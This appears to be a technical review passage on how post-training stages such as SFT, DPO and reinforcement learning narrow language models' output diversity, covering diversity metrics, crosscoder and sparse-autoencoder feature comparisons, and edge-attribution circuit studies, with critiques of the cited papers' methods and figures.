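Karouzos and colleagues also checked whether reasoning before answering made the Think models' answers alike. They suppressed the reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning block, and concluded that this never restored variety. Their own scores contradict that for all three summarization tasks. On summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model's embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse, beating a reference summary 12.5% of the time instead of 38.2%, so much of the added variety may be error. Still, the weights were the same in both conditions, so on this task the tuned network could produce answers nearly as spread out as the base model's, but reasoning first kept them close together.

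### Wrong answers removed, right answers narrowed

Some loss of variety is an improvement, because a base model that gets a problem wrong in five different ways gives more varied answers than a model that gets it right every time. To separate this loss from narrowing among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues computed embedding distance over all 16 answers and again over the correct ones only. If the distance among correct answers falls nearly as much as the overall distance, most of the loss is narrowing among correct answers.

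They report that such narrowing accounts for 83% of the loss on IFEval (a test of following precise instructions), 57–64% in mathematics and less than 10% on the coding test HumanEval. They give 38% for MBPP, another coding test, but the scores in their appendix imply 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think, so the 38% is probably the share due to removed errors. The same calculation gives somewhat higher shares for mathematics (60–71%) and IFEval (91–95%) than those in the text.

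The HumanEval figure is also less reliable than it looks. The base model solved 14% of the 164 problems in 16 attempts, so its diversity score for correct answers comes from at most 23 problems, while the tuned models' scores come from nearly all of them.

Karouzos and colleagues also measured the structural distance between correct programs, based on how little their syntax trees overlap. On MBPP, this distance fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think and 0.69 in Instruct. On HumanEval, it fell only from 0.59 to 0.53 in Think and stayed at 0.59 in Instruct. Tuning therefore narrowed the range of working programs on at least one of the two tests.

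The base model had less variety to lose in mathematics. Its correct GSM8K answers had a Vendi score of only 1.7, compared with 1.3–1.6 after tuning. But even modest variety can be useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers instead of a single answer raises the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, because its wrong answers differ from one another while its correct answers agree. The same method raises the Think model's accuracy by 0.4 points.

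Part of that contrast arises because Think's accuracy is already near the maximum, but the pattern also holds for models of equal accuracy. On algebra problems, the mathematics version of RL-Zero and the Think model without its reasoning both get about 49% right on the first attempt. RL-Zero's correct answers are about twice as varied, and voting raises its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think without its reasoning.

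### More varied words, more similar meanings

A model's answers can become more alike in meaning even as their wording becomes more varied. Karouzos and colleagues counted distinct sequences of one to five tokens across each set of answers and adjusted for length. For stories, this score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, the finished model, while embedding distance, a measure of difference in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

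Some of the rise in word variety comes from the sampling settings, which affect the base model's wording much more than its meaning. At its recommended settings, including a temperature of 1, the base model scores 0.36 for word variety in stories, still less than half of Think's score. On GSM8K, word variety fell instead, from 0.45 to 0.32 in Think.

A third measure gives yet another result. Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether pairs of answers imply or contradict each other, on a scale where 0 means each implies the other, 1 means no logical relation and anything higher means contradiction. On PRISM, a set of questions about contested values, Think's embedding distance fell by 78%, but its classifier score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04.

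That could mean that the model still takes opposing positions in similar language. However, the classifier compares the two answers sentence by sentence, in order, so answers that make the same points in a different order can also score near 1. Embedding distance doesn't measure how many viewpoints remain either, because a shared layout or tone may bring texts closer together even when their claims differ.

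### Compared with people

A base model may not be as varied as it should be, so some researchers compare models with people instead. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, asked models for the color they associated with each of 199 words. They simulated 150 people by changing the prompt or raising the temperature, and asked each simulated person twice. If people have different associations, one person's two answers should be closer together than answers from two different people. Human participants scored 15.82 on a measure of this gap, higher than any model. Preference-tuned models scored about 0.5 lower on average than their counterparts without preference tuning.

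In a second test, the models chose which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. Murthy and colleagues estimated the probability that the simulated population held more than one concept of each word. The human averages were 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference tuning lowered the models' probability by about 0.08. One model pair, built on Google's Gemma, was an exception in both tests.

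These comparisons come closer to isolating the preference stage than most. Murthy and colleagues studied five pairs of models, only one of which included a raw base model. They excluded that model from both tests because it gave too many invalid answers, so the remaining pairs all compare an instruction-tuned model with a preference-tuned one. But the models in some of these pairs also differ in their SFT data, and all the preference-tuned models in the remaining pairs learned from preferences generated by AI, not people. Murthy and colleagues also write about "conceptual representations", but they measured only the models' answers.

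Models can also be more varied than people. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures how often two independent answers to the same prompt match (52% for the 60/40 split in the earlier example) and divides this by the rate for people. On three large opinion surveys, answers from three of four small instruction-tuned models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. On programming problems, where the study measured structural similarity instead of exact matches, two Qwen models wrote more varied programs than human programmers, with a ratio as low as 0.74.

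After further SFT on about 3,000 human survey answers, all four models were typically within 10% of the human rate on every survey. Smaller amounts of data could move a model further from the human rate. One model that started close to it rose to 2.22 on one survey before recovering.

These results show that tuning does not always narrow a model's outputs. They are weaker evidence about preference fine-tuning, because the experiments used only SFT and started from models that had already been post-trained. The increases after DPO in Olmo 3 are better evidence that preference data can sometimes widen outputs too.

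Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well models predict the responses of about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. Post-trained models did slightly worse than their base models in almost every comparison. If tuning had only sharpened the probabilities by multiplying the logits by a constant, each model's most likely answer would have stayed the same and matched people's choices just as often. The post-trained models' most likely answers matched less often, so sharpening can't be the whole explanation. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't show which stage is responsible.

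### The preference stage's share

Early evidence that the preference stage itself can reduce variety comes from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), who examined SFT, reward modeling and RLHF separately in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. In summarization, RLHF gave less varied outputs than SFT, both for the same prompt and across different prompts, but they found no meaningful difference in instruction following.

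Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor in story writing across the training stages of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it fell by 42.3% at SFT and 20.5% at DPO. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the larger drop came at DPO, with 14.9% at SFT and 25.6% at DPO.

They also tested a public set of checkpoints from RLHFlow, an open project for preference fine-tuning. SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO and RLHF with PPO each lowered it further to 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly collects new preferences on the model's latest answers kept more variety. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data is updated as the model changes. Fresh samples alone can't be the reason, since PPO also uses them and kept no more variety than ordinary DPO.

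In each case, the preference stage's share is the diversity lost in that stage divided by the total lost across SFT and preference tuning. The OLMo 2 figures are ranges because they depend on whether each percentage is relative to the base model or to the previous checkpoint.

| Models | Measure | Preference stage's share of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | Embedding distance | 6% |
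| RLHFlow | Branching factor | 10% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | Branching factor | 22–33% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7B | Embedding distance | 38% |
| OLMo 2, 13B | Branching factor | 59–63% |

In four of the five cases, most of the loss came at SFT, and the preference stage accounted for between a twentieth and two-fifths of it. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was the exception. An average of the five numbers would mean little because there are so few cases and they differ in measures, tasks and training recipes.

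These shares also measure only what the preference stage removed after SFT. In the Instruct line, DPO reduced variety to 39% of the base model's level, almost exactly the level that SFT alone reached in the Think line. The 6% share for Think could therefore mean that its preference data had little narrowing effect, or that SFT had already removed what DPO would have removed. Telling these apart would require using the Think preference data to train a checkpoint that still had most of its variety after SFT.

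## Feature comparisons before and after fine-tuning

A model that has stopped giving certain answers may still have the features that used to produce them. To check, researchers list the model's features before and after fine-tuning and compare the lists. A lost feature should appear only in the first. Most studies have looked for new features instead, such as those for refusing harmful requests, so figures on losses tend to be in appendices.

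### One dictionary for two models

Researchers usually learn a model's feature dictionary with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network in two parts. An encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a long list of non-negative numbers $f_j$, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wh+b),\qquad \hat h=\sum_j f_j\,d_j+c$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each dictionary entry, or *latent*, has a direction $d_j$ and a strength $f_j$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but keeps the number of active latents small. With perhaps 100 active out of tens of thousands, many latents come to represent something recognizable, such as code syntax or flattery.

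Separate autoencoders for two models are hard to compare, because latent 500 in one dictionary has no relation to latent 500 in the other. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for both models. Minder and colleagues ran the same web and chat text through the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and recorded the activations of both at the middle layer. The encoder reads the two vectors together and produces a single set of numbers:

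$$f_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}+e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}}+b_j\right)$$

Two decoders then rebuild the two vectors from those same numbers, each with its own directions:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+c^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+c^{\text{chat}}$$

The length, or norm, of $d_j^{\text{base}}$ determines how much latent $j$ adds to the base model's reconstruction when it fires. If the base model lacks the concept, the decoder has no use for that direction and its norm should shrink toward zero. The relative norm difference puts this on a scale from 0 to 1:

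$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

Minder and colleagues call a latent *base-only* if $\Delta$ is at most 0.1, *shared* if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and *chat-only* if it is at least 0.9. A latent with a base norm of 0.1 and a chat norm of 1.0 has $\Delta = \frac12(1+0.9)=0.95$, so it counts as chat-only even though the base model's decoder still uses it at a tenth of the chat model's strength.

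A feature is labeled chat-only if its base norm is at most a fifth of its chat norm, and base-only if its chat norm is at most a fifth of its base norm. The formula would therefore classify a feature as lost if tuning weakened it by 80% but left it otherwise intact.

### How a shared concept can look new or lost

Even a norm of exactly zero doesn't prove that a concept is absent. The original crosscoder keeps its code sparse with an *L1 penalty*, which adds $\mu\sum_j f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$ to the training loss. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this penalty can cause a latent to be misclassified.

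They call one of them *complete shrinkage*. As a simplified example, suppose a latent fires with strength 1 and its concept contributes an amount $a$ to a model's activations. With a squared reconstruction error, the decoder norm $d$ minimizes $\frac12(a-d)^2+\mu d$, which gives $d=a-\mu$, or zero if $a$ is smaller than $\mu$. At $\mu=0.1$, a concept with $a=1.0$ in the chat model gets a norm of 0.9 there, but if it has $a=0.1$ in the base model, its norm there is zero. The latent then has $\Delta=1$, and the base model's weaker version of the concept ends up in the crosscoder's reconstruction error.

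The other artifact, *latent decoupling*, arises because the penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two model-specific ones. A shared latent that fires with strength $\alpha$ incurs a penalty of $\alpha(\|d^{\text{base}}\|+\|d^{\text{chat}}\|)$. Splitting it into one latent with only the base direction and another with only the chat direction incurs the same penalty and reconstructs both models equally well, so a shared concept that is split this way looks like one concept lost and another added.

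Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents in their L1 crosscoder, each with one base-only and one chat-only latent, whose directions were nearly identical (cosine similarity above 0.9). About 60% of these pairs fired mostly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models represent some concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts.

To test whether a chat-only latent is really absent from the base model, Minder and colleagues take its chat direction and find the multiple $\beta$ that best fits the base activations over many texts $x_i$:

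$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\|^2$$

They fit a second multiple to the chat activations and compute the ratio $\nu=\beta^{\text{base}}/\beta^{\text{chat}}$. The ratio is near 0 if the latent helps explain only the chat model and near 1 if it explains both models equally well. To find what went wrong, they repeat the fit separately on the reconstruction and the reconstruction error. A high ratio in the error points to shrinkage, and a high ratio in the reconstruction points to decoupling.

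They also trained a *BatchTopK* crosscoder, which has no L1 penalty and instead keeps only the strongest latent activations in each batch of text, an average of 100 per input. Its training does not directly push small norms to zero, and splitting a shared concept would use up two of the limited active latents instead of one.

The L1 crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B, but 2,132 of them (67%) had a ratio above 0.6. BatchTopK found 134, of which only one failed the same test. It was also better at finding real differences, with 301 latents whose ratios were below 0.2, compared with 13 for the L1 version. The same pattern held for other pairs of models:

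| Earlier and later model | Apparently new latents, L1 | Share with a ratio above 0.6 | Apparently new latents, BatchTopK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical tuning | 246 | 96% | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 |

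Of the 134 latents in Gemma, several respond to different kinds of harmful request, and others respond to jokes, missing information or the requested length of an answer. About 40% fire mainly on chat template tokens.

### Very few features exist only in the base model

The same analysis also gives counts of possible losses. Minder and colleagues list these in an appendix, for dictionaries of 73,728 latents:

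| Category | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

From the L1 figures, chat tuning would seem to have removed well over a thousand features. With BatchTopK, the number of chat-only latents falls by a factor of 24, and the number of base-only latents falls by a factor of nearly 300, to five. If post-training worked mainly by deleting features, we would expect far more base-only latents. Because the comparison covers all of post-training, the low total also limits how many features any single stage, including preference fine-tuning, could have permanently removed.

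However, this evidence is weaker than a direct test would be. Minder and colleagues focused on chat-only latents and didn't report scaling ratios for the base-only ones, so nobody knows how many of the 1,437 base-only latents were artifacts. BatchTopK also favors shared latents. It selects a latent that lowers the reconstruction loss by 0.6 in each model over one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model, so the dictionary could miss features that fine-tuning really removed. The chat model's activations are also larger overall, which raises $\Delta$ across the dictionary and makes latents less likely to be labeled base-only.

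The count of five base-only latents could also be too high, because the crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that one model lacks from a feature that both models have but that fires on different text in each. Some of the five may therefore still exist in the chat model.

The dictionary also misses part of what changed. It explains about 88% of the variance in the activations, and the rest could include rare features that tuning removed. To see how much the missing part matters, Minder and colleagues fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. Replacing the part of the activations that the dictionary reconstructs with the chat model's version closed 59% of this gap over whole answers and 78% near the start of answers. Replacing only the part it fails to reconstruct closed slightly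 more of the gap over whole answers.

Most of the evidence from this experiment still favors redirection over deletion. The gap between the two models' predictions was more than three times as large near the start of the answer as over the whole answer, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that tuning narrows the range of likely tokens most at the first few positions. Using chat activations at the template tokens and base activations everywhere else closed at least as much of the gap as adding the most chat-specific half of the candidate latents. A few positions in the prompt therefore account for much of the difference in behavior, at least as measured from the middle layer onward. A feature that matters only in later layers could still have disappeared.

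### SFT and reinforcement learning on the same problems

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, come closer to separating training stages. They trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For each model, they trained one copy with SFT on a 32-billion-parameter model's worked solutions and the other with RLVR using GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem and rewards each one relative to the group's average. They trained neither copy on preference data, so the experiment can show how SFT affects features but not what preference fine-tuning adds.

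Shi and colleagues first trained a separate crosscoder for each tuned model and its base. They then trained a single crosscoder on all three models, with three decoders, so that a feature means the same thing in each. To measure which model a latent $k$ belongs to, they divide its decoder norm in that model by the sum of its norms in all three:

$$\text{share}_{\text{SFT}}(k)=\frac{\|d_k^{\text{SFT}}\|_1}{\|d_k^{\text{base}}\|_1+\|d_k^{\text{SFT}}\|_1+\|d_k^{\text{RL}}\|_1}$$

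A feature with the same norm in all three models has a share of one third in each. A feature with a norm of 1.0 after SFT and 0.1 in the other two models has an SFT share of 0.83.

Most features in the two-model comparisons were about equally strong before and after training. But in the SFT comparison, many features were almost specific to the tuned model, and a smaller but noticeable group appeared only in the base model. Shi and colleagues conclude that SFT discards a considerable part of the base model's features. In the reinforcement learning comparison, few features were specific or nearly specific to either model. In the three-model crosscoder, many more features belonged mainly to the SFT model than to the reinforcement learning model. An experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave similar results.

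The claim that SFT abandons features needs more support. Shi and colleagues used the L1 penalty that Minder and colleagues had shown to be unreliable, and they didn't apply the scaling test. Shrinkage from the penalty could make a feature that SFT merely weakened seem to exist only in the base model. They also show the results as histograms without counts. The difference between SFT and reinforcement learning is more credible, because both comparisons used the same kind of crosscoder. But larger changes in feature strength also produce more shrinkage, so SFT may change feature strength more than reinforcement learning does without removing more features.

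The training runs also differed in more than their objective. SFT used a learning rate 50 times higher and trained on text written by another model, whereas reinforcement learning used the model's own answers. The experiment does rule out the KL penalty as the reason the reinforcement learning model's features stayed close to the base model's, because Shi and colleagues turned it off.

SFT also damaged abilities outside mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT, but only to 76.1% after reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether restoring any base-only feature recovered the lost accuracy, so missing features are a possible but untested explanation.

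To test features that reinforcement learning had strengthened, Shi and colleagues selected questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement learning model got right, then identified the features whose activation rose most on such questions across five tests. This left 50 features in one model and 16 in the other. Setting these features to zero made the reinforcement learning models miss 14–46% of the questions. Raising them to a fixed high value made the base models answer 12.5–56% of the questions correctly. Shi and colleagues infer that the base model already had the relevant circuitry but didn't activate it.

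That may be right, but selecting the questions this way guarantees that the base model starts at zero and can only improve. On four-option questions, a disturbance that made the model guess at random would raise its accuracy to 25%. Many of the gains are larger than that, but some are smaller, and Shi and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen features.

Their account of how features develop during training is less well supported. They trained a separate crosscoder for each of five checkpoints and found that the 50 most distinctive features stayed much the same throughout SFT but changed repeatedly during reinforcement learning. But they point out that separately trained crosscoders may learn entirely different dictionaries, so part of the apparent turnover could come from differences between the crosscoders. This is especially true of the reinforcement learning runs, where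 few features stand out clearly enough for every dictionary to find them.

### Features that reinforcement learning turns down

A fixed dictionary avoids that problem. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, pooled activations from a starting model and all its reinforcement learning checkpoints, trained one sparse autoencoder on the pool and then froze it. Each latent therefore keeps the same direction throughout. They define a feature's drift as the change in its mean activation between the first and last checkpoints:

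$$\text{drift}_f=\bar a_f(T)-\bar a_f(0)$$

The main experiment followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of training on mathematics. As in Shi and colleagues' experiment, the rewards came from checkable answers, and the starting model had already gone through post-training. The researchers measured activations at the end of each prompt, before the model wrote anything, so differences in the model's answers can't explain the drift.

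Only about ten of the 12,288 features changed substantially. Those that became stronger respond to arithmetic operators, the beginning or end of mathematical notation, paragraph breaks and the start of a new reasoning step. Two of the most strongly suppressed features respond to the people, objects and units in a problem and to the connecting text between steps. In other versions of the experiment, training suppressed features for wordy transitions and heavy formatting. In a model without instruction tuning, it suppressed features for garbled characters, stray code and excessive line breaks.

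Suppression, the part of the change that looks most like a loss, was more consistent across algorithms than amplification. When Du and colleagues compared GRPO with the older algorithm REINFORCE, the overlap on the Jaccard index (the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.61 for the most suppressed features and 0.28 for the most amplified.

Suppression in this study means a lower average activation, and some of it is useful. A model that stops producing stray code has a narrower range of behavior, but that is an improvement. The drop in the feature for people, objects and units is closer to a loss that would matter, but Du and colleagues don't show that the model became less able to represent the content of a problem.

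The set of active features also changed over training, and its Jaccard index with the starting model's set fell to 0.716. Du and colleagues describe this as 28% turnover, but if the two sets are the same size, about 17% of the original features dropped out and others replaced them. The number of active features per token stayed at 32, but the autoencoder enforces that number, so it can't show whether the model came to use fewer features.

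The dictionary also leaves about 52% of the variance unexplained at the start and 54% at the end, far more than Minder and colleagues' crosscoder does. The size of the drift varies widely between analyses, from a maximum of 0.06 in one to more than 0.4 in another, so its direction is more informative than its size.

Some of the behavioral results support the view that training makes existing mechanisms more active. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model only for correct answers inside a particular tag. Accuracy under this strict rule rose from 5% to 17.5%, but accuracy with formatting ignored rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Adding the amplified feature directions to the starting model's activations, with no further training, raised strict accuracy to 19.2%. The starting model could already reach many of the answers, and the formatting features made it put them in the required tag.

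Du and colleagues also identified a set of features that the model needs for arithmetic. These features exist both before and after training, but their activation during an answer fades in the starting model and persists in the trained one.

In a related model, they took 29 problems that it answered correctly only after reinforcement learning. The earlier version solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts, which is good evidence that these solutions were available before training. Detecting a loss would also require the reverse test, which checks whether the trained model can still solve, in 64 attempts, problems that the earlier model sometimes solved.

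### Six preference methods from the same starting points

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, studied the preference stage directly. They tuned each of three post-trained models (3 to 4 billion parameters) with six methods on versions of UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated answers. Besides PPO, DPO and GRPO, they used SimPO, ORPO and KTO, three variants of preference fine-tuning. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of two answers and needs no reference model. ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss. KTO learns from single answers labeled good or bad.

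Each run trained only a LoRA update, a small correction to the attention matrices that leaves the original weights frozen. This makes the comparison cleaner than one between a base model and a finished chat model, but probably also makes the changes smaller than full preference fine-tuning would. The starting models had already been through post-training, so any loss of diversity from earlier stages happened before the experiment began.

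The most informative results come from linear probes. For each pair of answers, Sinha and colleagues subtracted the rejected answer's activation from the preferred answer's and trained a classifier to distinguish the result from its negative. The table shows the classifier's accuracy at each model's best layer.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | SmolLM3 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference tuning | 84.4% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
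| PPO | 84.7% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
| SimPO | 84.6% | 89.1% | 76.6% |
| DPO | 80.3% | 84.7% | 76.7% |
| ORPO | 78.6% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
| GRPO | 94.6% | 94.8% | 81.8% |
| KTO | 95.8% | 97.0% | 92.2% |

The effect of preference fine-tuning on this representation therefore varies by method. DPO and ORPO made the difference between preferred and rejected answers harder to read in two of the three models, while GRPO and KTO made it easier in all three. PPO and SimPO had almost no effect, perhaps because these runs barely changed the models.

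A probe of this kind tests only one distinction, so a four-point drop after DPO doesn't mean that the model has fewer features. The information may have spread across several directions or become nonlinear. The comparison between methods also isn't fully controlled. ORPO used a learning rate ten times as high as DPO's and lowered Llama's score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10. According to the appendix, each method's probe also used the version of UltraFeedback that matched that method. KTO's version has independently labeled answers instead of pairs, which may have made its probe's task easier.

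The sparse autoencoder results deserve much less weight. Sinha and colleagues claim that ORPO suppresses important features, which may be true, but their figures don't establish it. They give a dictionary size of 4,096, but their main results follow features numbered 15132, 6910 and 10154, which a dictionary of that size can't contain. They also report training each autoencoder on 200,000 tokens in batches of 2,048, which is about 98 steps, fewer than the 100 planned for learning rate warmup. In Qwen3, they say that ORPO reduced one feature's median activation by 400%, but an activation that can't be negative can't fall by more than 100%.

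The crosscoder results have a different problem. Sinha and colleagues measure each latent by

$$\rho=\frac{\|d^{\text{tuned}}\|}{\|d^{\text{original}}\|+\|d^{\text{tuned}}\|}$$

In 17 of 18 runs, a latent counts as specific to the tuned model if $\rho$ is above 0.50. Equal norms give exactly 0.50, so a latent qualifies even if its norm is only 1% larger after tuning. A latent counts as specific to the original model if $\rho$ is below 0.40, meaning its tuned norm is less than two-thirds of its original norm, whereas Minder and colleagues require less than a fifth. In the same 17 runs, the lower limit for shared latents is higher than the upper limit. By the end of training, about 95% of the latents never fired. The runs also compare different layers, such as layers 12–14 of Llama for DPO and layers 23–25 for KTO.

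Sinha and colleagues conclude that every method preserved most of the original features, but that DPO rotated many of them and ORPO weakened them. It is plausible that most features survived small LoRA updates, and this agrees with the Gemma results. The differences between methods depend too heavily on the choice of thresholds and layers to count as evidence. A BatchTopK crosscoder trained on the SFT and DPO checkpoints of a model such as Olmo 3 would give a more direct count of the features lost in the preference stage.

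### What a preference objective uses when nothing can be removed

One can also ask how far preference training could get without deleting any features. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, froze two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models and an existing sparse autoencoder for each. They then trained a small adapter with SimPO on UltraFeedback. At one layer, the adapter reads the activation $h$ and decides how much to turn each feature up or down:

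$$u=Ah+b,\qquad v_j=\operatorname{sign}(u_j)\max(|u_j|-\tau_j,0),\qquad h'=h+\sum_j v_j d_j$$

The adapter changes a feature only when its signal for that feature is strong enough to pass the threshold $\tau_j$. On average, the adapter changed 95 features per token in the 2-billion-parameter model and 58 in the 9-billion-parameter model.

The adapter satisfied most of the preference objective by changing how strongly the model used its features, without changing the original weights. In the smaller model, it lowered the SimPO loss from 6.99 to 2.58, compared with 2.19 for full fine-tuning. In the larger model, it reached a loss of 2.46, lower than the 2.74 of a fully fine-tuned version.

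Ferrao and colleagues then used an automated classifier to sort the features by their descriptions. Style features concern layout, punctuation and formatting, while alignment features concern ideas such as honesty, ethics and safety. In the smaller model, the adapter raised style features from 19% to about 50% of active features and lowered alignment features from 23% to 13%. In the larger model, style features rose from 12% to 42% and alignment features fell from 19% to 9%. These shares are approximate because the classifier's agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to good.

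To find out which changes mattered, they switched off the adapter's control of each group and measured the loss again:

| Features the adapter could not change | SimPO loss, 2B model | SimPO loss, 9B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| All (original model) | 6.99 | 6.09 |

Style features mattered more than alignment features in both models. In the smaller model, blocking the style features undid 58% of the adapter's improvement, while blocking the alignment features undid 1%. In the larger model, the figures were 21% and 6%. Blocking both groups in the larger model undid only 45% of the improvement, so more than half came from features in neither group.

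This suggests that preference training could make answers more alike without removing the features for their content. If it pushes every answer toward the same layout and tone, the embedding distance between them can fall even though the model still represents many different ideas. Ferrao and colleagues didn't measure the variety of the answers, so this is still a hypothesis.

The adapter may also work differently from ordinary fine-tuning. It reduced the larger model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to zero, whereas the fully fine-tuned model scored 78%. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the features the adapter changed to satisfy the preferences were entangled with those needed for arithmetic. The model still had all its weights for arithmetic but could no longer use them to answer the questions.

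## Circuit studies: which pathways carry the behaviour

A feature can remain after fine-tuning even if the connections that carried it to the output have weakened. Researchers study those connections by changing part of the model's computation and recording how the output changes.

### Swapping activations and estimating the effect

*Activation patching* uses two runs of a model, for example on two prompts that differ in one name. The researcher saves activations from one run, inserts some of them at a chosen place in the other, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If the answer changes, the inserted activations carry information that affects it. The two runs can also come from a base model and its tuned version reading the same text, in which case patching measures how much of the difference in their behavior passes through that place.

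The same idea works for a single connection, or *edge*. The input $H$ of any component is a sum of earlier outputs, so a researcher can subtract one of those outputs, $O$, and see how much the loss $L$ rises. This takes a separate run for every edge. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates the effect of removing each edge as a gradient times an activation:

$$L(H-O)-L(H)\approx-\langle\nabla_H L,\,O\rangle$$

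One forward pass supplies all the activations and one backward pass all the gradients, so the method scales to models with billions of parameters.

The estimate assumes the loss changes linearly, which fails badly when the model is confident. Suppose one edge supplies all of the right answer's 6-logit lead over the only alternative. Removing the edge raises the loss from 0.002 to 0.69, but EAP predicts a rise of only 0.015. A variant called EAP-IG reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several steps between the original and altered activations.

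### More even connections after reinforcement learning

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, applied EAP to four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. This is a different team from the one that studied typicality bias. Three pairs consist of a model after SFT and the same model after online reinforcement learning, which trains it on answers it has just generated. DeepSeek-Math and a distilled Qwen model used GRPO, and Mistral used PPO. The fourth pair consists of Qwen2.5-7B after SFT and after iterative DPO, which refreshes its preference pairs only occasionally.

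The problems came from the mathematics datasets GSM8K, MATH and College Math. Zhang and colleagues kept problems that both models in a pair answered correctly and at similar length. They analyzed only the beginning of each answer, up to 3%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the average length. For each answer $k$, EAP gives a matrix whose entry $W^{(k)}_{oi}$ is the strength of the edge from output $o$ to input $i$. They summarized these matrices in three ways.

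*Activation intensity* is the average absolute strength over all $n$ answers and all edges:

$$\frac{1}{n\,n_o n_i}\sum_{k,o,i}\left|W^{(k)}_{oi}\right|$$

*Information complexity* is the entropy of a histogram of those absolute strengths, where $p_b$ is the share of edges in bin $b$:

$$-\sum_b p_b\log p_b$$

*Distribution kurtosis* is large when a few edges are far stronger than the rest. For each answer, with $\mu^{(k)}$ as the mean edge strength, it is

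$$\frac{\frac{1}{n_on_i}\sum_{o,i}\left(W^{(k)}_{oi}-\mu^{(k)}\right)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n_on_i}\sum_{o,i}\left(W^{(k)}_{oi}-\mu^{(k)}\right)^2\right)^2}-3$$

and Zhang and colleagues average it over answers.

For DeepSeek-Math on MATH, at the longest truncation, kurtosis fell from 303 to 189 after reinforcement learning. If every edge were either fully on or off, that would be a change from about one active edge in 310 to one in 195. Intensity rose by 7% and information complexity from 0.27 to 0.29. Their published scores give the following totals across all datasets and truncations, apart from a few settings that ran out of memory:

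| Change after training | Online reinforcement learning (30 comparisons) | DPO (11 comparisons) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intensity rose | 26 | 3 |
| Information complexity rose | 24 | 6 |
| Kurtosis fell | 27 | 11 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the DPO changes as weak or inconsistent, which is accurate for the first two measures, and intensity never changed by more than 5%. But kurtosis fell in every DPO comparison, by 9–18%, which overlaps with the 10–28% drop in the distilled Qwen model after GRPO. By this measure, DPO made edge strengths somewhat more even, with no sign of narrowing.

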